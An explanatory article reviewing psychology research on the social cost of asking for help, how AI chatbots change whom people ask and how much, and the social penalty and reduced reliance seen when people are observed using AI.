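# How removing the social cost of asking for help changes reliance on AI and the checking of its answers

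## What makes asking for help costly, and what kinds of help do people ask for?

Help-seeking means asking someone else for help with a problem that one cannot, or would rather not, solve alone. Psychologists first studied it mainly in medicine and social welfare, and later in classrooms and workplaces. Much of their work concerns people who need help but do not ask for it. Since the early 2020s, many people have also been able to ask AI chatbots, which answer typed requests in ordinary language. They can do this without a colleague seeing the question and without owing anyone a favour. Researchers are now studying the effect on how often people ask for help, what they ask for and how carefully they check the answers.

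Suppose a woman in her second week in an accounts office cannot get a spreadsheet to match two lists of payments. The man at the next desk would probably know why. But she would have to interrupt him, he already explained something similar on Monday, and she does not want to be the new person who can't write a lookup formula. She struggles for twenty minutes, then pastes the formula into a chatbot and gets a corrected version within seconds, without anyone in the office knowing she was stuck.

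### What asking costs

The social cost of asking for help is the respect a person expects to lose, or the obligation they expect to take on, by asking. Much of it concerns self-presentation, or managing how one appears to others. Bohns and Flynn (2010) observed in *Why Didn't You Just Ask?* that even a minor request can invite rejection and expose a gap in one's knowledge. Potential helpers tend to underestimate how much these risks matter to the person asking. Bohns and Flynn asked undergraduate teaching assistants at the start of a semester how many students would come to them for help. The assistants predicted 17.8 on average, but 14.7 came. Volunteer peer advisers on a business degree overestimated by more, predicting 12.6 when 7.6 came.

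The students may have needed less help than the advisers supposed, so those counts are not enough to show that embarrassment kept them away. In a second study, 232 people considered the same four situations, some as the person in need, some as a potential helper and some as an onlooker. Those imagining themselves as helpers rated the likelihood of a request at 4.02 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.44 among those imagining themselves in need. Those in need also expected more awkwardness, which accounted for part of the gap.

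A request also takes the helper's time and attention. Bamberger and Geller (2011), in *The Impact of Help-Seeking on Individual Task Performance*, note that colleagues may come to regard frequent requests as nagging and grow less willing to help. People who receive help at work spend time later returning it, and some would rather not be indebted. Nelson-Le Gall (1985), in *Help-Seeking Behavior in Learning*, reviewed experiments in which people with high self-esteem were less likely than others to ask for help if they expected to be unable to reciprocate.

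Asking for help briefly places one person below another in status, and how much that matters depends on who the two are. Druian and De Paulo (1977), in *Asking a child for help*, gave 26 college-age people a spelling test and let about half of them ask a child for help and the rest an adult their own age. People asked the child less often, even though the experimenters presented both helpers as equally good spellers. The sample is tiny, but later work on gender also suggests that the same request can hurt some people more than others. Research by Rosette, Mueller and Lebel, described by the Association for Psychological Science in *The Leadership Style That Can Make Men Look Inferior*, found that male leaders who asked for help looked less competent to others, while asking made no difference to the ratings of female leaders.

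These are all drawbacks that people expect before they ask, and their expectations are often too pessimistic. Flynn and Lake (2008) found in *If you need help, just ask* that people underestimate how often others will agree to a direct request. In *Surprisingly Happy to Have Helped*, Zhao and Epley (2022) studied 2,118 American adults using imagined scenarios, recalled experiences and live encounters, and also found that those who needed help underestimated how willing others were to give it. They overestimated how much they would bother the helper too, according to Chicago Booth, the business school where Epley works. So the man at the next desk might well have welcomed the question, but she can't know that and has to decide based on how she expects him to react.

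Asking for help can also mean admitting to oneself that one is not coping, which falls outside the definition of social cost because it involves no audience. Nelson-Le Gall describes an experiment that Tessler and Schwartz published in 1972, in which students listened for neurotic behaviour in recorded dialogues after being told that success depended on their own mental health and intelligence. They could consult written guidelines for help. Students with high self-esteem did so later and less often than students with low self-esteem, although reading guidelines imposes on nobody. An experimenter may still have been watching, so the experiment doesn't rule out the effect of an audience, but it suggests that some reluctance to ask for help could remain even with a chatbot.

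People often don't ask for help for reasons that have little to do with fear of judgement. Butler (1998), in *Determinants of Help Seeking*, had 1,029 pupils aged 10 to 12 rate possible reasons for not asking for help in mathematics lessons. The ratings formed three clusters: wanting to master the work independently, wanting to hide poor ability, and doubting that help would get the task done any sooner. Only the wish to hide poor ability reflects a social cost. A pupil who wants to work the problem out alone gains nothing from privacy. A pupil who thinks help is slow might ask a chatbot because it is fast, but that would be an effect of speed rather than of a lower social cost.

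Workplace researchers call the choice of whether to ask for help the help-seeker's dilemma. Chow, Deng and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI-Induced Social Erosion* that a worker must weigh the likely benefit of help against the psychological and social costs of asking, above all the risk of looking less competent to peers and supervisors. Staying silent is also risky, because a hidden problem can grow into a more expensive one, and late or faulty work makes the worker look incompetent later. Cleavenger and Munyon (2015), in *Overcoming The Help-Seeker's Dilemma*, tried to ease this dilemma with a computer channel for requests, and people asked sooner when the channel gave them more anonymity. Nelson-Le Gall saw a similar dilemma in schools, where pupils are supposed to turn to the teacher for help but also to show that the teaching has worked, and the teacher and classmates may take a question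 as proof that it has not.

### Asking for a hint and asking for the answer

Early studies of personality often treated asking for help as a sign of dependence that a child should outgrow, and later ones mostly recorded whether a person asked. Nelson-Le Gall argued in 1981 that the purpose of the request matters more. In her terms, instrumental help-seeking is asking for just enough help to do the task oneself, typically a hint or an explanation. Executive help-seeking is asking someone else to supply the answer or do the task. In the accounts office, "Which part of this formula should I be looking at?" is instrumental, and "Could you fix this and send it back?" is executive.

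The distinction between executive and instrumental requests also applies fairly well to chatbots. *LLM Chatbots in High School Programming* (Valle Torre, Specht and Oertel, 2025) gives "Can you just give me the answer to this problem?" as a typical executive request. One of the stronger students in the study made an instrumental request, asking the chatbot to explain the difference between a single and a double equals sign in code.

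Nelson-Le Gall thought that some problems call for executive requests, and that the harm comes from repeatedly relying on others for more help than one needs. She counted the ability to turn down unnecessary help as part of the skill of seeking it. She also thought that asking takes some knowledge, because a person has to know roughly what they are missing before a hint can help. Questions therefore tend to be most frequent among people with intermediate expertise, who know enough to ask but still have something to ask about. A complete beginner who requests the whole answer may not know enough to ask a narrower question.

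The psychologist Arie Nadler drew a parallel distinction in the late 1990s, and research on work has largely adopted his terms. Autonomous help-seeking is asking how to do something so that you can manage alone next time ("Can you show me how you match these lists, so that I can do next month's?"). Dependent help-seeking is asking someone to solve the problem now ("Can you match them for me?"). Nadler's terms overlap almost entirely with Nelson-Le Gall's, which describe the purpose of a particular request, but his also describe a person's habitual style, which a questionnaire can measure. *Dispositional differences in seeking autonomy- or dependency-oriented help* (2017) reports testing such a questionnaire on 1,047 people from three cultural populations. In the job settings, supervisors gave higher performance ratings to people who said they preferred autonomous help-seeking.

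A worker can score high or low on both the autonomous and dependent styles, and the correlation between them was only −0.20 among the 110 call-centre workers whom Bamberger and Geller followed. The workers, all new recruits at an Israeli telecommunications firm, filled in the questionnaire after one month. Six months later they reported how much help they had sought from each teammate, and the firm's records gave the number of calls they handled per hour. Across the whole group, asking for more help had no clear relation to performance. Workers who asked more handled more calls per hour if their style was strongly autonomous or weakly dependent, but there was almost no link among workers whose style was weakly autonomous or strongly dependent. Half of the original recruits had left before the second survey, and the study's design cannot prove that asking for help led to more calls.

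Bamberger and Geller's explanation only partly applies when the helper is a machine. In their account, a dependent asker gets a solution but learns little, so they need help again when the same problem returns. Colleagues tire of the repeated requests, and the asker turns to people who are more willing but less able, and gets worse help. A chatbot doesn't tire of requests, so the asker has no need to turn to worse helpers, but they still need help each time the problem returns.

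Asking for help can also lower coworkers' opinion of the asker, depending on the kind of help requested. *Asking how to fish vs. asking for fish* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2021) reports a field study and three experiments with written scenarios that reproduced its core findings. Coworkers rated people who asked them to solve a problem outright as less competent, and lower competence ratings went with worse job evaluations from supervisors. Asking to learn, or autonomous help-seeking, did not change coworkers' ratings in either direction, according to a University of Illinois summary. But people who asked this way felt more competent, and their performance ratings rose with that feeling. Chen told the Illinois News Bureau, for *'Autonomous help-seeking' on the job pays dividends for workers*, that such requests also signal independence and improve a person's reputation among coworkers. That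 may happen in some offices, but the coworkers' competence ratings do not support this.

The team also found that circumstances influence which kind of help people want. Demands that offered a chance to learn were associated with autonomous requests, and red tape, office politics and unclear roles with dependent ones. This seems sensible, since few people want to become skilled at handling paperwork.

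### A simple rule for when to ask

In the Illinois result, only one of the two kinds of request carried a penalty. The example below uses invented numbers to illustrate what might follow from removing that penalty. It assumes that a person asks for help when its value exceeds the social cost plus the time cost.

Suppose the new employee has ten questions in a week, worth 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10 to her. If asking a colleague has a social cost of 5 and a time cost of 1, she asks only the four questions worth more than 6, which have a mean value of 8.5. If the social cost falls to 0 and the time cost stays at 1, she asks the nine questions worth more than 1, which have a mean value of 6.

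Her average question is now more trivial, but she is much better off. With the social cost, her four questions brought her 34 points of value at a cost of 24, a net gain of 10. Without it, nine questions bring her 54 points at a cost of 9, a net gain of 45. Of the extra 35 points, 20 come from removing the social cost of questions she would have asked anyway, and 15 come from the five questions she used to keep to herself. A chatbot log full of small questions is therefore not, by itself, evidence that people have become lazy or helpless, since removing the social cost of asking should produce the same kind of log.

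The rule ignores the chance that the asker gets no useful reply. *Why people don't ask for help at work* (HEC Paris, 2017), a press release on research by Newark, Bohns and Flynn, reports that employees also consider how likely they are to get help and how good it will be. The rule can include this chance by multiplying the value of each question by the asker's estimate of the chance of a useful reply. If she puts that chance at one half, her most valuable question has an expected value of 5, which is less than the cost of 6, so she asks nothing all week. Since people tend to underestimate this chance, a helper that nearly always replies could prompt many questions even if its answers were no better than a colleague's.

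The same arithmetic applies to choosing which kind of help to ask for. Suppose she can ask for a hint, worth 6 to her with a social penalty of 1, or the whole answer, worth 8 with a penalty of 4. Suppose also that both take the same time, so time doesn't affect the choice.

| Request | Value | Social penalty | Net value with penalty | Net value without penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hint | 6 | 1 | 5 | 6 |
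| Whole answer | 8 | 4 | 4 | 8 |

She asks a colleague for the hint but a chatbot for the whole answer, although she values learning equally in both cases. With the colleague, the answer is worth 2 more than the hint, but its embarrassment penalty is 3 higher, so she chooses the hint. If both penalties shrink by the same proportion, a reduction of more than a third is enough to make her prefer the whole answer.

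This prediction still needs to be tested, and there are decent reasons to think it might fail. The employee may count what a hint will save her next month. If that raises the hint's value from 6 to 9, she prefers it whether or not anyone is watching. Requests for an explanation may also often be the embarrassing ones. Asking a colleague for the third time what a lookup formula does reveals more ignorance than asking him to fix one because the report is due. Valle Torre and colleagues note that some students may feel more comfortable asking a chatbot basic or repetitive questions than asking a teacher. If many of those questions are requests to understand something, privacy should increase instrumental asking.

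Fear of judgement may be what drives people to ask for whole answers. Bamberger and Geller, drawing on research into motivation, describe people who treat any need for help as a test of their ability and therefore want the problem gone quickly. Consistent with this, people in the 2017 questionnaire study who preferred dependent help also tended to want to avoid doing worse than others. If this explanation is right, people would ask for whole answers less often when nobody could judge them for asking.

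### What else changes when the helper is a chatbot

A private question to a chatbot exposes no inability to another person and sets up no expectation of a favour in return, as Chow and colleagues point out. They cite a study by Zhai and Qu in which people felt less indebted after getting help from AI than from colleagues, and sought more help from AI as a result. If nothing else differed between the two kinds of helper, one could compare them and read off the effect of social cost. A good deal else differs:

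- Delay. The reply arrives in seconds, at any hour.
- Effort. The asker does not have to work out who would know, or wait for a good moment to interrupt. She does have to put the problem into writing.
- Refusal. A colleague may be busy or unwilling. A chatbot turns down few ordinary work questions.
- The helper's knowledge of the asker. The man at the next desk knows that she is new and remembers what he explained on Monday. He may also know that one of the payment lists changes format every quarter, which she would not think to mention.
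- The form of the help. Older tutoring programs gave hints in steps and ended with a bottom-out hint, one that in effect gives the answer. Chatbots typically start with a complete explanation, Valle Torre and colleagues note, so even a pupil who wanted only a nudge may get the solution.

Under the illustrative rule, suppose asking a colleague has a total cost of 6 points and asking a chatbot has none. Switching to the chatbot takes the employee from four questions to all ten, whether the 6 points were 5 of embarrassment and 1 of time or the reverse. Removing only the embarrassment would have taken her to nine questions in the first case and five in the second. Counting questions before and after a chatbot arrives therefore can't show how much of the increase comes from removing embarrassment. An experiment can show this if it changes who sees the question but keeps the helper, the wait and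 the answers the same.

Reliance means acting on an assistant's output. It is a behaviour, while trust is an attitude, so someone may doubt a formula the assistant corrected and still use it because her report is due at noon. Overreliance means accepting output that is wrong. If she pastes in the formula without checking it and it happens to be right, she has relied on the assistant but not overrelied.

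Verification, or checking, is any step she takes to find out whether the formula is right before she uses it. She could run it on last month's lists, for which the office already has the correct total. Whether that is worth ten minutes depends on how likely an error is and how much harm it would do. She could also ask the man at the next desk whether it looks right. He would be a good person to ask because he knows about the quarterly change of format, but asking would show him that she had needed help with a lookup formula.

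## Do people ask more when no one can judge them?

People seem to ask more, or at least sooner, when nobody can see them asking, especially if they are doing badly and others will see the result. The clearest evidence comes from a few laboratory experiments, all older than today's chatbots. Research on AI has mostly found instead that many people would rather take an embarrassing problem to a machine than to a person. That changes whom they ask, but they may not be asking more than before.

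### Experiments that made asking private

Shapiro (1978), in *Help Seeking*, came close to changing only who could see a request for help. Participants judged how neurotic other people were, in a task like Tessler and Schwartz's. They were falsely told they were doing poorly, and could consult guidelines for help. Shapiro separately varied whether participants performed the task in public and whether they consulted the guidelines in public. They were most likely to seek help when their performance was public but their help-seeking was private.

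The help came from written guidelines, so participants had no helper to inconvenience or repay, and concern about appearances is the most likely explanation. People can lose esteem by asking for help or by failing in front of others, and private help can help them avoid both. This applies to the accounts employee when she uses a chatbot, because her manager will see whether the payment lists match but need not know how she matched them. If she were practising formulas at home, she would have no public failure to avoid, and Shapiro's result gives less reason to expect privacy to make her ask more.

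Ten years later Karabenick and Knapp replaced the human helper with a computer. According to Moore, Sanders and Looby, in *Can We Chat Privately?*, they had students choose between help from a person and automated help. They concluded that the privacy of a computer can increase help-seeking when failure is likely, and suggested that students were avoiding embarrassment. This is closer to the choice people face with a chatbot, but it isolates social cost less well than Shapiro's design, because a computer also takes up nobody's time and never gets impatient. Nor will the result hold for every computer helper, since humanlike assistants can deter some people from asking, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Will I Look Dumb?*

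Cleavenger and Munyon put people in a work scenario designed to make them fail, then measured how long they waited before requesting help. Everyone had access to a computer channel, while other conditions varied. Before the work period ended, 83% had asked for help. People asked sooner when they were anonymous, but also when helping was the norm and when their goals depended more on one another's work. An office might therefore make it easier to ask for help by encouraging a norm of helping, even if questions aren't anonymous.

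People can ask sooner without asking more often. If the accounts employee asks after two minutes instead of twenty, she may save eighteen minutes of pointless struggle on a question she would have asked anyway. Or she may ask about a problem she would have solved herself in the tenth minute. Both count as faster help-seeking in this experiment.

People also have to believe that their questions will stay private. Moore and colleagues analysed a survey of 532 students at a large American university about live chat, in which students type questions to a librarian instead of walking up to a desk. Each extra point on a five-point scale of anxiety about seeking information went with 32% higher odds of a stronger intention to use the chat. After the researchers adjusted for students' worries about what might happen to their information, the figure rose to 51%. Those worries seem to have held back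 some of the students who otherwise found chat most attractive. The survey recorded intentions at a single moment, so it can't show that anxious students went on to use the service more.

People may notice an effort to protect their privacy without feeling much less embarrassed. *For You, Not for Everyone* (2026) compared two versions of a robot tutor that gave critical feedback, with 20 people in each group. One version adapted its behaviour to whether someone else was nearby. Participants rated that version as more aware of privacy and more socially competent, but the evidence that it reduced embarrassment was inconclusive. One participant felt awkward simply because someone else was there. The groups were small, and participants were receiving criticism rather than deciding whether to ask for help.

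### Choosing an AI adviser over a human one

People often think a human expert will give better advice than an AI, so someone with an embarrassing problem has to weigh the quality of the advice against the risk of judgment. Vereckey's *Clients prefer AI to human advisers when the details are embarrassing* describes three experiments on this choice by Eric So of the MIT Sloan School of Management and Abigail Sussman and Fiona Yang of Chicago Booth. The researchers combined the two considerations into a "competence-judgment gap" and found that it was a better predictor of whether people would disclose a problem than either consideration alone.

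In one experiment, 965 people imagined a problem such as heavy credit card debt. Some were told that the cause was beyond their control, such as unavoidable medical bills, and others that it was embarrassing, such as frivolous spending. Most people preferred to explain the problem to a human rather than an AI, except when the cause was embarrassing. Another experiment, with 744 people, varied how embarrassing the problem was and how competent the human and AI advisers were. People would choose the AI if it seemed competent enough, or if the problem, such as getting caught overstating their professional qualifications, was embarrassing enough.

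The remaining experiment asked people to describe an embarrassing financial or technical problem of their own to a human or an AI adviser, and paid them more for disclosing more. Two independent reviewers scored the descriptions. People tried to justify their behaviour 33% of the time with a human and 15% with an AI. This is better evidence than an imagined choice because the problems were real and making excuses is a sign that someone is thinking about how they look. But everyone in the experiment described a problem to an adviser, so the result shows how people ask for help but not whether they are more likely to ask an AI.

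A preference for AI can hide two different changes. In the invented example below, a human adviser's help is worth 8 points to a client and an AI's is worth 6. Only being judged by the human reduces these values, and the client asks no one if the net value would be negative.

| Cause of the debt | Cost of judgement | Net value of human help | Net value of AI help | Choice without AI | Choice with AI |
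|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical bills | 1 | 7 | 6 | Human | Human |
| Frivolous spending | 4 | 4 | 6 | Human | AI |
| Secret gambling | 9 | −1 | 6 | Nobody | AI |

The client with the spending problem switches from the human to the AI and ends up 2 points better off overall, even though the advice is worth 2 points less. The client with the gambling problem would otherwise have told nobody, so the AI adds a request for help and a gain of 6 points. An experimenter who asks only which adviser they prefer will record "AI" for both. The prediction that an AI option will spur some people in embarrassing situations to seek help is plausible, but a choice between two advisers can't show how many of them would otherwise have stayed silent.

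The example is probably too favourable to the human adviser. In *AI Financial Advisors and the Surprising Ways We Put Trust in AI*, Zaino quotes the paper's argument that fear of judgement can keep people from disclosing what would make expert advice worthwhile. A client who tells a human adviser about the debt but not the gambling may get a sensible repayment plan that fails within a month. A less expert adviser who hears about both might be more useful to that client.

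People also differ in how much judgement they expect from a human. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports three studies in which people chose whether to share an emotional experience with a human or an AI. Those who chose the AI saw it as much less judgemental than a human, with a large standardised difference of 1.17. Those who chose a human thought humans and AI were equally non-judgemental. If requests for practical help work the same way, an AI helper would spare some people a lot of expected judgement and others almost none. Interviews with keen AI users would then give an exaggerated picture of how much judgement matters to everyone else.

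*Exploring online help seeking tendencies*, which reports three studies including one of actual user behaviour, found that people who had difficulty with a practical task preferred human agents to service robots. People doing something for enjoyment showed no notable preference. Service robots may be a poor guide to how people treat current chatbots, but the result fits a trade-off between getting competent help and avoiding judgment, since people have little reason to give up a more competent helper when the problem isn't embarrassing.

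### What students say about their reasons

Students often mention judgement when they explain why they use AI, but it is hard to tell how many it affects. Al-Sibai's *The Secret Reason So Many College Students Are Relying on AI* describes a survey of 460 students by researchers at the University of North Carolina at Charlotte. In the survey, 40.2% said they used AI in their studies very frequently and 38.9% occasionally. Students named anonymity and a lack of judgement among AI's attractions, but the researchers did not count how many students mentioned them. The survey therefore only weakly supports the article's headline.

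Heavy use of ChatGPT doesn't always mean a lot of asking for help. The presentation *Generative AI Tools Adapted by Higher Education Students* (Bong, Oyarzun and colleagues, 2025) sorts 110 mentions of what students used ChatGPT for. Writing and content creation came first with 23, followed by academic and educational assistance with 20. A student who has ChatGPT draft an email isn't necessarily stuck, and might never have taken that task to a teacher. The team collected its data in March and April 2024, and the 293 students in this part of the analysis came from 36 states.

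*Uni students are using AI to 'ask stupid questions'* (de Mello Heredia) describes a much larger Australian survey, in which 49% of 6,960 students at four universities used AI for feedback on their university work in late 2024. They found AI feedback about as helpful as feedback from teachers (84% against 82%) but trusted it much less (60% against 90%). Some said they could ask repeatedly without feeling like a burden. One student wrote that AI let them ask "stupid questions that I'm too ashamed to ask my teacher".

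That student's remark is good evidence that some questions would go unasked without AI, although the student might have asked a friend or searched the web. It can't show how common these questions are, or how much the student's shame mattered compared with the teacher being asleep at midnight. The gap in trust doesn't show which mattered more either, because students may accept less reliable feedback to avoid embarrassment or to get it before the deadline.

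People can usually report that they felt embarrassed, but they are less reliable about what they would have done without a chatbot. A better survey would ask students about specific questions they recently asked a chatbot and whom they would have asked instead. Some would still guess wrong, since a student who thinks they would have gone to office hours may be overestimating how diligent they were.

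Evidence from a real course is closer to actual behaviour. In *Chatbots Mitigate Help-Seeking Avoidance*, Gaskin, Blondeel and colleagues (2024) used AI chatbots as anonymous teaching assistants in an introductory information systems course. They focused on introverted students, who may worry about how they come across, and students from under-represented groups, who may fear confirming a stereotype about their group. The chatbots significantly increased students' willingness to seek help. But they also answered in real time, which gave shy students who would otherwise have to wait for office hours a reason to use them besides anonymity.

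People also misjudge how much they use a tool, so logs of actual use can help where self-reports are unreliable. *How Can Chatbots Improve the Gender Gap in Information Systems?* used a chatbot programming tutor's logs to repeat an earlier study that had relied on students' reports of their own use. It again found that use improved students' confidence in their ability to do the work, with a larger effect for women. More confident students might ask more questions because they are less afraid of looking foolish, or fewer because they need less help, so the finding can't be used to measure how much they ask.

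### New questions and redirected ones

Suppose the accounts employee used to ask a colleague four questions a week and now asks a chatbot ten. Four of the ten replace the questions to her colleague. Of the six extra questions, perhaps three get her past problems she couldn't otherwise have solved, and she would have worked out the other three herself. The chatbot's log would show ten questions however they divided among these three kinds, and a survey that asks whether she uses AI for help would record a yes.

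*Avoiding Social Judgment, Seeking Privacy* (2026) examines why mothers move from Facebook groups to AI. The groups often included relatives, friends and neighbours, and strangers sometimes criticised a mother's parenting before offering a suggestion. Posting anonymously helped only partly, because the group's administrators could still see who had written the post. Some of the questions mothers now ask AI are probably ones they would otherwise have asked the group. Others may be new, because mothers were uncomfortable raising their children's developmental problems or their own emotional struggles in the groups.

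People also keep things to themselves because they don't want to be a burden. *Structured Exploration vs. Generative Flexibility* (2026) describes a field study of an AI system for changing health habits, which included a diary. Participants wrote about anxiety, overwork and the death of a relative, and shared more than they normally would with other people. One described these as things they "wouldn't want to bother like my friends about". This suggests that people may tell a machine things they would otherwise have told nobody, although a diary entry isn't a request for help.

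Convenience can change where people ask for help even when they feel no shame about asking. *The Effects of Generative AI on Computing Students' Help-Seeking Preferences* (2024) reviews earlier research which found that students tend to start with the most convenient source and move on to sources that take more effort until they have what they need. A chatbot is convenient enough to come first for almost anyone. If its answer is good enough, the student never asks the teacher. A fall in questions to teachers could therefore look like students avoiding judgement when they mostly want a faster answer.

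Zhai and Qu come closer to connecting social cost with later asking. They found that people felt less indebted after help from AI and then sought more of it. But those people also felt more autonomous, perhaps because they could ask at any hour and ignore the answer. People who seek more help from AI may also be seeking less from colleagues. In three of six studies by Raveendhran and Foulk (2026), people similarly reported less fear of negative evaluation after receiving support from AI than from a human. The studies concerned emotional support and well-being, so they help explain why someone might return to an AI but don't show that people ask for help more often.

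Even a modest number of new questions could help a lot if they come from the students who most need help. Moore and colleagues describe another study, by Karabenick and Knapp (1988), in which the students who struggled most were less likely to seek help than those who struggled moderately. Karabenick and Knapp thought embarrassment and low self-worth might be responsible. If they were right, private help would do the most good for students whose trouble a teacher may not notice because they keep quiet.

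The weakest students may also stay silent because, as Nelson-Le Gall points out, a person has to know roughly what they are missing before they can ask about it. Privacy doesn't supply that knowledge, but it makes it less embarrassing to begin with "I don't understand any of this" and find out from the reply what to ask next. After that, they may find it easier to approach a person. *Overcoming the Stigma Barrier* (2024) suggests that chatbots can serve people who at first hesitate to go to a human expert. For them, a question to an AI might lead to an extra question to a person rather than replace one.

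Some students who could benefit from AI feedback don't know they can get it. In the Australian survey, 28% of those who did not use AI for feedback, or about one in seven of all students surveyed, said they had not realised it was possible.

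## Has the social cost gone, or has it moved?

A chatbot spares people the judgement of a human helper, but other people can still find out that they used it. The accounts employee might mention it herself, her manager might glance at her screen, or the company might read its logs. Anyone who finds out may think worse of her than if she had asked a colleague. At least part of the social cost seems to have moved from asking for help to being seen to use AI.

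### What people think of AI users

*Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) reports four preregistered experiments with 4,439 people on how people expect to be judged for using AI and how others judge them. *People who use AI may pay a social price* (Dolan, 2025) describes the designs. In the first experiment, 497 people imagined doing a work task with generative AI or an ordinary dashboard tool. Those who imagined using AI expected managers and coworkers to see them as lazier, more replaceable, less competent and less diligent. They also said they would be less likely to tell others about the tool.

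The second experiment suggests that they were right to worry. Another 1,215 people read short descriptions of employees who had help from AI, help from a coworker or no help. They rated the AI users as lazier, less competent, less diligent and less independent than both other groups. The employee's age, gender and occupation made no difference. For the accounts employee, the comparison with coworker help matters more than the one with a dashboard, because her alternative to the chatbot is a colleague.

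Observers judge AI users more harshly because they think AI gives more help than a coworker does, according to Dataversity's *How Does the Use of AI Impact People's Perceptions of You?*. This would fit Liu and colleagues' finding of a penalty only for requests to solve a problem outright. Observers who hear that an employee "used AI" can't tell whether she asked for a hint (an instrumental request) or a finished spreadsheet (an executive one). If they assume the spreadsheet, they could judge her as if she had made an executive request even when she only asked for a hint.

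In the hiring experiment, Reif and colleagues first had 801 people do a visual task and report how often they used AI. Another 1,718 people then acted as managers and chose between candidates who used AI daily and candidates who never used it. The managers' pay depended on how well their candidate performed, which gave them a reason to set aside any dislike. Managers who did not use AI tended to prefer candidates who never used it, while managers who used AI frequently tended to prefer daily users. In the fourth experiment, with 1,006 people, the penalty also depended on the job. It was strongest for manual tasks, such as handwriting notes, and disappeared for digital tasks, such as sending personalised emails, where raters thought AI users slightly better suited to the work.

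If the penalty comes mainly from people who don't use AI, it should shrink as more people take it up. Recent evidence is mixed. *New research shows honesty about AI use at work is backfiring*, by the software company Atlassian, reports that 94% of American knowledge workers in its spring 2026 survey used AI at work. Yet in an experiment the company ran at about the same time, 961 such workers rated a colleague who had written an email summarising a business proposal. Everyone saw the same email, but those who read that the colleague had used AI were 24 percentage points less likely to recommend them for a prominent project. The penalty nearly vanished among raters whose own teams celebrated AI use. Atlassian concludes that employers should change their culture, but it did not assign people to teams, and those who already like AI may end up in teams that celebrate it.

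Reviewers of identical computer code also rated an engineer's competence 9% lower when they believed the engineer had used AI, according to *The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work* (Acar, Gai and colleagues, 2025). The penalty was larger for women and older workers, unlike in the second experiment by Reif and colleagues. Reviewing technical work may bring out stereotypes that reading a short description of an employee does not, but the two studies differ in too many ways to be sure.

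Some people will pay to punish AI users. In *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (2026), 491 participants could give up some of their own money to reduce the earnings of people who had earlier completed a task with or without a language model. On average, they destroyed 36% of the earnings of those who had relied on the model entirely. These were strangers in an online experiment, and office workers usually can't reduce each other's pay, but the result shows that disapproval can go beyond a low rating on a questionnaire.

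Strangers also made the judgements in the experiments by Reif and colleagues. Reif told Dolan that the penalty could be weaker where the evaluator already knows the person. Someone with a long record of good work might be judged less harshly, but the accounts employee is in her second week and has no such record.

### When an evaluator can see the reliance

People who fear this penalty might avoid AI, hide it or use it more carefully. Almog (2026), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, came close to testing this directly by varying whether an evaluator could see how far workers relied on AI. He hired 450 American freelancers through Upwork to sort 50 blurred images into 16 categories, such as "bear" or "oven". After each answer, the worker saw an AI model's recommendation and, if it differed, could switch to it or keep the original answer. He told the workers the model was right 85% of the time.

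The workers earned $10 and hoped to be among the 30% whom the company would invite back at double the pay. A human resources specialist would score them for the invitation. In the private condition she would see only each worker's final accuracy, while in the public conditions she would also see how often the worker had switched to the AI's answer. All the workers knew what she would see and that she had been told to pick the people likely to be most accurate at the same AI-assisted task.

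| | Reliance private | Reliance visible |
|---|---|---|
| Images on which the worker switched to the AI's answer | 30.5% | 26.2% |
| Final accuracy | 79.1% | 76.4% |

Visible reliance therefore made workers do worse on the one measure the specialist was supposed to care about. Almog explains this with a rule for when to switch to the AI's answer. If nobody sees the switches, a worker should switch whenever their confidence in their own answer is below the AI's accuracy. If they expect a penalty for switching, they should subtract that penalty from the AI's accuracy and switch only when their confidence is below the result.

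The workers' judgements of others suggest how large that penalty might be. Almog had some of the workers he rehired score the profiles of 20 other workers, with a financial incentive to choose accurate partners. Each extra percentage point of accuracy raised a score by about 1 point, while each extra point of AI reliance lowered it by 0.36. A worker who expected the specialist to score like this would switch to the AI's answer only when less than 49% confident in their own, since 0.85 − 0.36 = 0.49. At 60% confidence, they would keep their own answer, even though switching would raise their chance of being right by 25 percentage points.

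Almog tried to reassure one group of workers by telling them that the specialist already knew about their strong records on the platform, but they relied on the AI just as little as the others whose reliance was visible. He meant this to imitate an evaluator who knows the worker, so it is some evidence against Reif's hope that familiarity reduces the penalty. But one sentence of reassurance doesn't come close to replicating months of working together.

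Workers seemed most worried about appearing to lack confidence in their own judgement. When they could choose a trait for the company to praise in public feedback, 11.9% of the private group chose confidence in their own judgement, compared with 25.8% of those who thought the feedback would also reveal their AI use. Almog had reminded the second group that heavy reliance might concern future employers, which may have caused some of the worry. But the reminder came after the sorting task, so it can't explain the fall in reliance.

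Money wasn't necessary for the effect. In an earlier experiment, reported in *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns*, Almog (2025) gave 220 people much the same task and paid a bonus only for a correct answer. Everyone finished with a video call of a minute or two to learn whether they had won the bonus. Half knew that the caller would also compare their use of AI with the average. This half switched answers on 39.5% of images, compared with 44% for the others, and their accuracy was 78.2% rather than 80.9%. The effect was strong among non-white participants and absent among white participants, but the larger Upwork experiment found no such difference.

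The Upwork workers did not check AI more carefully when they were observed. They spent about two seconds longer on their first answers, which became no more accurate, and no longer deciding whether to switch. They also became no better at telling good recommendations from bad ones. Their caution helped them no more than rejecting recommendations at random would have. When Almog took the private group's results and randomly cancelled 14% of their switches, the gain from AI fell to 20.4 percentage points, almost the same as the observed workers' gain of 20.3 points.

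The workers could check a blurred image only by looking at it again, whereas the accounts employee could run her formula on last month's lists. If a manager counted how many of her formulas came from a chatbot, she would probably use fewer of them, but the manager would have no reason to expect her to test them better. Almog did not test showing the evaluator whether workers had checked, which might have had a different effect.

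Relying on the AI helped in these experiments because it was much more accurate than the participants, who got about 55% of images right on their own in the Upwork experiment. If the AI had been less accurate than the participants, the same reluctance to rely on it would have raised their accuracy. Participants also didn't have to ask for help, because the recommendations appeared automatically. The experiments therefore isolate the social cost of being seen to accept AI help, which may differ from the social cost of being seen to ask for it.

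### Feeling judged by the assistant itself

Some people may feel judged by a helper that seems human, even when no person is watching. Daeun Park, Sara Kim and Ke Zhang tested this with word puzzles in *Don't Want to Look Dumb?* (*Psychological Science*). Participants had to find a word that went with three others, such as "bath" for "room", "blood" and "salts". According to the Association for Psychological Science, an on-screen icon automatically gave 187 people in an online study hints on the harder puzzles. Some saw an ordinary computer icon, and others saw one with a face and a speech bubble. The humanlike icon caused more embarrassment, but only among people who believed that intelligence is fixed.

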